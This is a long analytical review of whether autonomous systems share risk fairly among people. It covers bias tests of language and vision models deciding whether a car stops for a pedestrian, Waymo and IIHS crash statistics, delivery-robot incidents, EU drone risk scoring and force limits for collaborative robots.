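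But the gap between 61% and 92% overstates the effect of the word "female". The models tended to stop more often when the text gave no personal information, so part of the gap may come from mentioning the person's sex at all. Comparing "female" with "male" avoids this problem, and Qwen-3 still stopped significantly more often for "male". The problem doesn't explain the disability result, because "able-bodied" and "nondisabled" also add personal information, yet they were among the labels for which Qwen-3 stopped most often.

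The scene describes somebody about to cross on foot, so the word "paralysed" may have led the models to infer that the person would not step into the road. That would be a poor reason to keep driving, but it would not be prejudice. This inference does not explain why "nonspeaking" and "ADHD" were also among Qwen-3's lowest-ranked labels, since neither condition stops anyone from walking.

It is also unclear whether the models inherited these habits from human drivers, as the paper's title suggests they can. Nearly all the studies that Haddad and colleagues review found either that drivers yield more to women or that there is no difference, while Qwen-3 stopped less for women. On disability, Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Harrell in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane. A more recent English study found no significant difference for people with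 a wheelchair or walking stick. The most consistent bias in FairYield therefore has no counterpart in this evidence on human drivers, and Yoldas and colleagues leave its cause to later research.

### Traits that call for more caution

Equal treatment is the right standard for religion or skin tone, because neither affects how a person crosses a road. Some of the other traits in the test call for different treatment. A blind pedestrian cannot see the car, a deaf one cannot hear it, and a child may run without looking. A good driver would slow down earlier for all three, so it would be appropriate for a model to stop more often for them.

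However, all these reasons support more caution, so none could justify stopping less often for a disabled person than for anyone else, as Qwen-3 did. A useful test of these traits would therefore count a lower stopping rate as a fault but allow a higher one.

This also complicates the remedy that Yoldas and colleagues favour, which is to filter out personal information before the driving model receives it. They suggest this because the models tended to stop more often without such information. The model that described the photographs introduced some personal details without being asked, mentioning the pedestrian's sex 258 times. But a filter that removed every personal detail would also remove "child" and "blind". A developer would have to decide which details a car may use, and whether it may use them only to slow down.

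### Comparing the stopping decision with a guess about the person

It is easy to change one word in a text but hard to find two photographs that differ only in the people they show, so Yoldas and colleagues used a "self-consistency" test for vision-language models. They kept only the images for which a model answered yes to two questions: whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether the car would have to stop to let them cross safely. They then asked the model separately whether the car should stop and what it guessed the pedestrian's sex, religion, skin tone and other traits to be, and compared the stopping rates across those guesses.

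| Vision-language model | Typical stopping rate | Differences by the model's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black and Southeast Asian people; 10% for White, Hispanic and East Asian people |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for "fair white" skin, 6% for "brown", 0% for the darkest |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for Indian people, below 4% for most other groups |

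GPT-4o refused to guess people's traits, so the researchers had to leave it out. A safeguard against profiling thus prevented a test for discrimination.

The low stopping rates are more alarming than the gaps between groups. After answering that the person was about to cross and that the car needed to stop, each model usually answered that the car should not stop. Models that contradict themselves this often are unfit to drive, whoever is crossing. The gaps also differed between models. SPHINX stopped more often for people it perceived as Black, while Qwen-2.5-VL stopped less often for people it perceived as having the darkest skin.

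The second test also cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the scene, as Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model outputs "stop" for 10% of daytime images and 2% of night images, regardless of who is in them. Suppose it also classifies 10% of the people in 800 daytime images as dark-skinned, and 50% of those in 200 night images, because everyone looks darker at night. It will then stop for 9.0% of the people it classifies as light-skinned and 5.6% of those it classifies as dark-skinned, although skin tone had no effect on the decision. These figures are invented, but the gap is similar in size to some of those in the table.

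Editing the photograph would remove much of this problem. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructed an image model to change a person's face to match one of ten combinations of race and gender, and to leave the rest of the picture as it was. The method would need adapting for driving, because a pedestrian's face takes up very little of a street photograph and a new face can clash with the body and clothes.

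### Trolley-style choices

In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) gave language models crash dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed. The car can swerve into a concrete barrier, which endangers its passengers, or carry on and hit a group of pedestrians. The researchers varied the size of each group, the shares of women and of people aged 5 to 29, each person's risk of dying, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, these variations make 13,122 scenarios.

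GPT-4o Mini and Mistral-Large chose to save the pedestrians in every scenario, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did so in almost all. A model that always saves the pedestrians is following a fixed priority for them, whatever explanation it gives. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as a tendency to minimise overall harm. But in 3,078 of the scenarios, or 23%, the expected number of deaths (group size times risk of death) is higher for the passengers than for the pedestrians, so saving the pedestrians is the deadlier option.

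Only GPT-4 varied its answers enough for a statistical analysis. It too usually saved the pedestrians, but its odds of saving the passengers were about nine times higher when all of them were aged 5 to 29 than when none were, and about three times higher when all were women than when all were men. The effect of jaywalking is unclear. Xu and colleagues write that the models blame pedestrians who break the law, but their decision tree shows GPT-4 sacrificing pedestrians who are crossing legally, so either the text or the tree must have legal and illegal crossing reversed.

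Who gets saved depends heavily on the model. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test by Takemoto in which Llama 2 preferred to save passengers, and one by Vida and colleagues in which Llama 3 and PaLM 2 leaned towards saving the smaller group. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match the public's answers steadily better in the Moral Machine, an online survey of such dilemmas. A model can match the public better without being fairer, because the survey measured how far age and social status sway people's choices, and the model can copy those preferences.

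### Larger models in ordinary traffic

A model's priority for pedestrians in a crash dilemma is weak evidence of how it would drive on an ordinary day. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) on four everyday situations. For each situation, they sampled 1,500 variations in weather, traffic, speed and the people involved, and offered the models an aggressive, a neutral and a cautious option.

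At a crosswalk, the pedestrian could be a child, a student, an elderly person, a police officer or a pregnant woman. GPT-4o and Llama always chose the neutral option, which was to slow down but keep moving while working out what the person would do. DeepSeek chose it 1,428 times out of 1,500. The test offered only three options, so it could miss small differences, but it showed nothing like Qwen-3's large gaps. This consistency also has a drawback, because the models almost never chose to stop or slow right down for a child. They did take more care behind a child on a bicycle, where they were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to stay behind instead of overtaking.

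The passenger's hurry had a much larger effect. When the car had to merge onto a motorway, it could force its way in even if other drivers had to brake hard. The passenger was either in no hurry, late for work or in need of a hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in urgency raised the chance of a forced merge by 19 percentage points, averaged over the three models. Many people would accept the risk to other drivers in a medical emergency, but when the passenger is late for work, the car imposes that risk only to save a little time. The models were also more likely to force a merge when the researchers wrote the same request in French or Chinese instead of English.

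### Distance from a working car

None of the models in FairYield, the crash dilemmas or the everyday tests is deployed as a driver. Most of those in FairYield have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Yoldas and colleagues chose that size partly because they lacked computing power and partly because larger models are hard to run inside a car. They gave the models no examples or extra training for driving, and asked each yes-or-no question about a single description or still image. A working car has more than one view of a pedestrian, and other software may brake regardless of the language model's answer. The results are a reason to test any driving system built on such a model, but they do not estimate how often a car would fail to stop.

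Researchers have started to run comparable tests on models that plan a car's movement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examines several, including Alpamayo-1.5, which turns images and language into driving actions. It edits a pedestrian or the lighting in a real camera image and measures whether the planned path becomes more or less cautious. These edits test whether the pedestrian affects the plan at all. Replacing one pedestrian with another in the same place would extend the "all else being equal" test from written scenes to the path a car would take.

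## What crash records of driverless fleets show about who is hurt

Crash records cover the whole vehicle on real streets, while tests of detectors and language models examine one part of a driving system at a time. Almost all the usable records come from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers do. An independent study confirms that Waymo's cars crash less overall but has too few cases to confirm the benefit for any of those three groups. Neither source can show whether children or disabled people benefit equally.

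### Injury crashes by type of road user

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers (per million miles) | Waymo (per million miles) | Reduction | 95% range |
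|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 (0.34) | 7 (0.03) | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 (0.24) | 9 (0.03) | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 (0.16) | 8 (0.03) | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 (1.49) | 15 (0.06) | 96% | 94–98% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 (0.62) | 88 (0.32) | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 (0.27) | 2 (0.01) | 97% | 90–100% |

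The last column is calculated by applying the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, to Waymo's count. The calculation accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, because it treats the expected number as exact.

Chance alone cannot explain any of these reductions. But the uncertainty ranges for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists overlap, so the three groups may benefit equally. The gap between junction crashes and front-to-rear crashes is real, and front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of 58. That is too few to break down by type of road user.

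### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total.

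For injury crashes, Waymo also adds an estimate of those that human drivers never report to the police. A federal study put that share at 32%, so each reported crash counts as 1 / (1 − 0.32), or about 1.47 crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would still be 89% for pedestrians, instead of 93%, and 73% for motorcyclists, instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national average for all injury crashes, but people may report a collision with a pedestrian more often than a minor one between two cars. If so, the correction is too large for pedestrians and too small for car occupants.

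The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard for Waymo to meet. It also does not adjust for the time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages.

### An independent count

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 159 met this test. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%.

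The numbers for individual groups are very small. A ratio of 1 in the next table means Waymo and human drivers crashed equally often per mile.

| Crash involving | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

All three ranges include 1, which would mean no difference from human drivers. The cyclist figure is consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high.

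More miles have since narrowed the uncertainty, but the two sources also disagree about how often human drivers hit cyclists. Waymo's benchmark is 0.24 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.05 police-reported crashes. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the areas covered. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives more weight to dense districts, which probably have more cyclists.

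Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive. But against the IIHS figure, Waymo's nine cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles would be a reduction of about a third instead of 86%, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance. The comparison is crude because the two sources cover different years and define a crash differently. Still, the size of the benefit for cyclists depends heavily on the adjustment for location.

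Teoh and colleagues also judged who contributed most to each of the 159 crashes, some of which involved other companies' cars or cars with a safety driver. The automated car was definitely or possibly the main contributor in 6 of the 20 crashes (30%) with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people on scooters and similar devices, and in 17 of the 139 other crashes (12%). The sample is small, but it suggests that automated cars are less often blameless in crashes with people who have no vehicle body to protect them.

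Waymo's record may not apply to other fleets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers the figures needed to calculate a crash rate. An older comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), looked at Cruise, a former competitor. It found no dramatic difference between Cruise's driverless cars and human drivers in crashes with vulnerable road users. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

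### People inside and outside the car

The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt or where each of them was, so nobody can use them to calculate a separate injury rate for vehicle occupants.

Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself are 95% rarer than in the human benchmark (0.05 against 1.06 per million miles), while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are 82% rarer (0.29 against 1.61). Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off only in another vehicle, which is 0.24 against 0.55, a reduction of roughly 56%. People in other vehicles therefore seem to benefit less than people in the Waymo. Part of this difference may reflect the type of crash, since a car's front airbags seldom go off when it is hit from behind.

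When Waymo cars are in collisions, they are usually the ones hit. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the uncertainty range for the second figure just includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed the federal reports for all companies and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

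Abrupt braking could contribute to this imbalance. Jang looked for signs of it but found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary no more often than human-driven ones. That check would miss a car hit while still slowing down.

About half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, which further complicates the comparison. In Jang's data, 66% of human-driven vehicles in the more severe crashes were in a crash that injured someone, compared with 28% of all driverless cars and 44% of those carrying people. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Having fewer people on board to injure is a benefit, but it doesn't protect pedestrians. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most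 of the overall reduction.

### What the crash reports leave out

The federal form appears to have no coded field for the age, disability or race of the person struck. Teoh and colleagues had to use the narrative, the company's own short account, even to identify pedestrians and cyclists. Their list of changes that would make the form more useful to researchers did not mention any of those three traits. A company might mention in the narrative that the person was a child, but companies had redacted at least part of nearly every narrative and the whole text of some.

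Narratives also omit facts and can favour the company. Jang had a language model read the narratives and decide which vehicle had struck the other. According to the coded damage, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang attributes the errors to the way operators describe events. In at least 237 of 512 crashes for which the form listed a police agency, the narrative did not mention the police. Narratives could also leave out a victim's age or wheelchair.

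People who are hurt without any contact with the car are missing from Waymo's comparison too. It includes only crashes in which the Waymo made contact with something, because police records count human drivers' vehicles on the same basis. If a pedestrian breaks a wrist jumping back from a Waymo, the comparison excludes the injury.

These gaps matter because a large fall in total injuries can hide a much smaller benefit for one group. The overall ratio of Waymo's crashes to the human benchmark is a weighted average:

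R = Σ w_g · r_g

Here w_g is group g's share of the crashes expected from human drivers, and r_g is the ratio for that group alone. For pedestrians, R is 7/93, or 0.075. Suppose, using invented figures, that children made up 10 of the 93 expected crashes and 5 of the 7 that happened. The reduction would be 50% for children and 98% for adults, while the published figure would still be 93%. If children made up 5 of the 93 and all of the 7, Waymo would be hitting them more often than human drivers do. Any group that makes up less than 7.5% of the expected crashes could be worse off than with human drivers without any change in the total. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be worth checking because detectors miss children more often than adults in tests.

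### Where the cars drive

Waymo's mileage comes from five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The benefit varies by area. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, although Waymo had only two crashes there.

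Waymo also publishes its mileage, along with human crash counts and mileage, for small squares on the map. A researcher could match the squares to census data to find out which neighbourhoods the cars use most. Neither Waymo's safety summary nor the IIHS study does this, so the income, race and age of the most exposed residents are unknown. Crashes from the summer of 2025 are harder to match because the federal form had no zip code field between June and September.

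More driverless traffic can make a neighbourhood safer or more dangerous, depending on how much human driving it replaces. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that threshold depends on how many human-driven miles the taxis remove. Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so its taxis could drive about 5.6 miles (1/0.18) for every human-driven mile they removed before injury crashes rose. In a district that the taxis only cross on the way to another fare, without removing other traffic, each mile adds some risk.

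### Trade-offs in individual cases

These figures don't include the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, which happened three years before federal reporting began and with a human operator in the car. Investigators found that the car's software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians and delayed hard braking for one second to limit false alarms.

Braking during that second at 7 metres per second squared, the system's own limit, would have taken about 16 mph off the car's speed, ignoring the time the brakes need to take hold. A car travelling at 45 mph, the cap on Uber's tests in Tempe, would have slowed to about 29 mph and lost more than half of its kinetic energy.

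Driverless cars can also injure the people inside them. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises records that TechCrunch obtained from the US workplace safety agency. Sudden braking and swerving injured at least 24 test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Most people would still want the car to brake for the children, even though protecting them injured the driver.

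Zoox test drivers said their cars still braked too hard in July 2026, sometimes for things that were not there. Those false alarms are harder to defend, because they hurt the driver without making anyone safer. Calculating a rate from the 24 injuries would require the number of miles or hard stops. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes these injuries because it covers only cars without a driver. It would also exclude a paying passenger's whiplash from a hard stop, unless something hit the car.

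Choosing where to stop creates a different conflict. A taxi that pulls into a cycle lane lets its passenger get out beside the kerb, but forces cyclists out into traffic. If it stops in the traffic lane, the passenger has to cross the cycle lane, and drivers behind may run into the taxi. Driving on to a free space avoids both problems but means a longer walk, which some disabled passengers cannot manage. According to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026), Waymo had warned some months earlier that avoiding cycle lanes was "too high a bar".

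Waymo has also applied for a patent on software that would recognise from posture when a cyclist or pedestrian is falling, so the car could respond. This might protect a cyclist who falls near a moving Waymo, but it would not reduce the number of cyclists who have to ride around a parked one. If a cyclist doing so swerved into another car's path and was hit, the crash would not count against Waymo, because nothing had touched the taxi.

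In another 2026 case, federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo struck a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues mention the inquiry but report no findings. The important questions for the division of risk are how fast the car was going before the child appeared and how hard it then braked.

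## Delivery robots, drones and robots that work beside people

People who walk past a delivery robot or live under a drone route often gain nothing from the machine and never agreed to be near it. Both facts matter in moral arguments about imposing risk. People who share the road with driverless taxis can at least ride in one. Delivery robots and robot arms do less damage than a car when they hit someone, but the harm depends more on the person they hit. The evidence comes mostly from single incidents and from the design rules engineers follow.

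### Collisions on the pavement

Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter through West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 when he collided with a delivery robot. Chaney says in KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) that the robot repeatedly blocked him, cut in front and stopped, so that the scooter hit it, and then backed into the scooter. The operator, Serve Robotics, said the robot had tried to give way and then stopped completely, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025).

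Both accounts could be true. Stopping is the obvious response for a robot that can't tell what a person will do next, much as braking is for a car. But a robot stopped on a pavement is an obstacle, and the person has to avoid the collision. Most pedestrians can step around it, but someone on a scooter may not have room.

The same conflict occurs at dropped kerbs, the short ramps between pavement and road. The pedestrian charity Living Streets reports in *Delivery Robots* that the University of Pittsburgh banned the robots after one blocked a student's way to the only dropped kerb. In Britain, a robot run by Starship Technologies, the largest operator, collided with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Warnes (2026), in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*, reports that Starship accused Living Streets of "selectively editing" a video and said Green had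 moved into the robot's path. Green replied that dropped kerbs exist for wheelchair users, who cannot choose to cross elsewhere.

The most serious injury claim comes from Arizona State University, where a Starship robot knocked over an employee in September 2023. According to a police report obtained by 404 Media, the robot abruptly changed direction, and later reversed towards the woman while she was still on the ground. Starship offered her its insurance details "and promo codes" for its delivery service. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the woman, a parking attendant, has since sued. She is now 73 and says the fall fractured her spine and left permanent injuries, according to 商傳媒's *矽谷科技遊說英國政府成功 擬開放送貨機器人上人行道引爭議* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Starship says that accidents in general are extremely rare, and that it insures every robot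 and accepts liability. It reports more than 11 million deliveries, but calculating a collision rate would also require a full count of collisions.

A robot can also hurt people it never touches. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and hit the robot, and up to nine passengers were hurt, many of them standing. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports Starship's explanation that night lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals led the robot to misread the light. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) also covers the crash. A count of contact crashes, such as Waymo's, would have missed these injuries if the bus had stopped before hitting the robot.

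### Wheelchairs, white canes and children

Starship Technologies has been unusually open about which disabled people its robots recognise. According to its *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), the robots can now identify wheelchairs and other mobility devices. When a robot detects one, it behaves more cautiously and a human supervises it more closely. If the robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, the operator takes over and reverses the robot out of the way. This rule allocates risk in the wheelchair user's favour, but it works only if the robot recognises the wheelchair.

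The robots do not yet reliably recognise white canes, and they steer around a blind person as they would around anyone else. Starship wants them to announce themselves, but they can't do so yet. For now, they hum as they move. In Starship's tests with the charity Guide Dogs UK, the dogs ignored the robots and treated them like street furniture. That is reassuring about frightened dogs but less so about collisions because, unlike street furniture, the robots move.

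Some disabled people benefit from robot deliveries. Starship says that a quarter of its regular UK customers are disabled or live with someone who is. But a blind pedestrian who encounters a robot outside is usually not the customer who chose to use it.

For children, the main concern is the robot's weight and speed. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, cites crash tests in which a 60 kg robot travelling at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children, whose heads and torsos it can strike directly. Most current robots weigh at most 45 kg and travel at up to 7 km/h, but Idaho and Florida allow up to 16 km/h. Kinetic energy, half the mass times the speed squared, gives a rough comparison. It is about 85 joules for a 45 kg robot at 7 km/h, 280 for the crash-test robot at 11 km/h, and 590 for the crash-test robot at 16 km/h.

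### Rules for pavement robots in 2026

British law does not clearly permit or forbid delivery robots. The Highways Act of 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, but it is unclear whether the robots count as carriages. A letter from a transport minister, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots* (Hendy, 2025), advises that they are probably mechanically propelled vehicles but leaves the decision to the courts.

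In May 2026 another transport minister, Simon Lightwood, told Parliament that the government had not approved any pavement robot operation in the UK (Parallel Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026). In July, Lightwood said that existing schemes run in partnership with local authorities, but Living Streets (2026) wrote to the transport secretary that at least one had started without telling the council. The government is seeking powers for official trials through the Regulating for Growth Bill. It has promised to study the effect on "the most vulnerable groups" during the trials and to consult the public before making permanent rules (UK Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026). Disabled pedestrians in Milton Keynes have had to share the pavement with delivery robots since 2018, at least eight years before that study.

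The charity Living Streets wants an outright ban on delivery robots. It cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots should not be on pavements, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), which does not give the poll's sample size or dates. The head of Deliveroo, which is introducing its own robots, replied that such worries arise "on paper in theory" and that the robots blend in once people see them working.

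Rules elsewhere range from banning delivery robots to treating them almost like pedestrians. Toronto banned them in 2021 over access for disabled people, and a large part of Chicago has also banned them. In another part of Chicago, several robots made by the company Coco changed route at once in August 2026 and blocked a pavement. The company apologised (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians, giving them much the same right to the pavement as people.

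### How European regulators score a drone flight

Drone regulators have gone further than most in quantifying how many people are exposed to risk. In the European Union, an operator whose flight is too risky for the general rules usually has to complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets out the current version in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). New applications in Finland have had to use this version since 31 March 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*.

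SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the flight. EASA chose the figure to match the risk from crewed aircraft, which it regards as socially acceptable. The target does not cover people who take part in the flight, who should give informed consent.

The operator first describes the flight and marks out the area at risk, which consists of the planned route, a margin for abnormal situations and a buffer where a falling drone could land. The operator then finds the most densely populated part of that area and looks up a ground risk class. The table gives the classes for three sizes of drone.

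| People per km² in the densest part | Up to 1 m wide and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

From "under 5" to "under 50,000", the classes follow a simple formula:

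class = 2 + k + log₁₀(D / 5)

Here D is the upper limit of the density band, and k is 0 for the smallest drones, 1 for the next size and so on. Each extra point therefore stands for ten times as many people.

In the third step, the operator can subtract points for safety measures. Flying at times or places with fewer people subtracts one or two points, and so does a parachute or another way of softening the impact, depending on how well the operator can prove the effect. The operator can subtract one point if the drone can't break through a roof and buildings protect most of the people below. If the final class is still above 7, the flight needs the much stricter approval that applies to certified aircraft.

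Steps four to six score the risk of hitting other aircraft. Step seven combines both scores into an assurance level from I to VI, which limits how often the operator may lose control of the drone. At levels I to III, the authorities may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the requirements, while levels V and VI require a type certificate like an airliner's. The last three steps cover keeping the drone inside its area, meeting 17 safety objectives and assembling the evidence.

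### Why routes move towards thinly populated places

For example, a three-metre drone might fly a 40-kilometre route, one kilometre of which passes over a suburb with 3,000 people per km². The whole flight is in class 6 because the class depends on the most densely populated part of the route. If the operator goes around the suburb and stays over farmland with 30 people per km², the flight drops to class 4. The detour lowers the class without a parachute and reduces the paperwork.

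It also saves lives on average. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is roughly

λ · D · A · p

where λ is the chance of losing control in an hour, D is the number of people per km², A is the area the falling drone would strike, and p is the chance that a person it strikes will die. Cutting D from 3,000 to 30 cuts the expected deaths by 99%.

But the risk to any one person below the drone does not depend on D. If the drone could come down anywhere within an area S, that person's risk is λ · A · p / S, however many neighbours they have. The detour moves that risk from people in the suburb to people on the farms. SORA may even allow the risk to each person on the farms to grow, because it sets the same target for expected deaths everywhere and so allows more frequent failures where fewer people live. The next table uses invented units and one square kilometre of ground.

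| Route | People below | Risk to each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the suburb | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Over farmland, same drone | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Over farmland, drone that fails 100 times as often | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |

The third row shows the most that the target alone would allow. A company that flies the same drones everywhere will stay near the second row, which is a good result overall. Even then, if every operator in a region takes the same detour, the same few households will have all the flights overhead. SORA scores one operation at a time, so the class for each flight would not show this.

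The score also depends on where the authorities think people are. EASA built its population map from the 2021 census, which records where people live, so a crowded beach or a field full of fruit pickers can look empty. Operators can submit better data and authorities can demand it, but an operator has little reason to volunteer figures that would raise the score. The deduction for buildings applies when most people are under cover, so it overlooks anyone working or sleeping outdoors. SORA also counts only deaths, so the risk of a nonfatal injury, such as a child's broken arm, adds nothing to the score.

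### Force limits for robots that touch people

Factories increasingly use collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people without a fence. Contact will happen, so engineers limit how hard it can be. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, the limits are now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for industrial robot installations. Each body region has a limit on force, which matters most for broad, padded surfaces, and one on pressure, which matters most for edges and tools. The limits distinguish between clamping, when the person can't get away, and bumping, when the robot merely pushes them, because people can take much more from a bump.

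The clamping limits are based on a study at the University of Mainz. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that the study measured the onset of pain in 100 people at 29 places on the body. DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the procedure. The researchers held each subject still with devices such as vacuum mattresses and used a test machine to find the pressure at which pain began. This gave a range of thresholds for each place, from which a standards committee can choose a limit. If the committee chose the median, half of the subjects would already feel pain at the limit.

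The limits for bumps rest on weaker evidence. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* notes that ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that first set them, took them from surveys of earlier literature. DGUV (2019) called most of the specification's values provisional. A replacement devoted to such thresholds, ISO 15066-1, has been in preparation since June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

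An engineer then has to turn a force limit into a speed. If the body behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force of a bump at speed v is

F = v · √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where m_R is the moving mass of the robot and m_H the mass of the body part. Suppose that k is 25,000 newtons per metre, m_R is 10 kg, m_H is 40 kg and the limit is 280 newtons. The robot may then move at up to 0.63 metres per second. For somebody who can tolerate only half that force, the safe speed is 0.31. The employer has to choose between a slower robot for everyone and a higher risk for the frailest person nearby.

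The Mainz subjects were healthy adults. A single limit does not protect even adults equally, since later measurements on 112 people showed that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. Pain is a cautious limit for healthy workers, who will normally feel it well before any injury, but an old person with brittle bones, thin skin or numb feet may be injured by a force that hardly hurts. ISO (2025) lists access by "the public or non-working adults" alongside molten metals and acids, so the standard, which is written around workers, treats such access as a special case. Personal care robots come under a separate standard, ISO 13482.

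Children are shorter than adults as well as weaker, so a robot may hit them on a different part of the body. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的* (方, 2026), a report for China's *People's Daily*, describes two accidents. In March 2024, a serving robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked down a running child not yet four years old and cut the child's brow. In June 2026, a robot dog controlled by another child in Wuhan hit a two-year-old on the forehead as she crouched to play with it. Both machines would probably have struck a standing adult on the leg or body. Checking a robot's force against the limit for an adult's thigh therefore doesn't show whether that force is safe for a child's head. In the Chaozhou case, the court made the restaurant pay half of the loss because the restaurant could not prove that it had taken enough care, and left the other half with the family for failing to watch the child.

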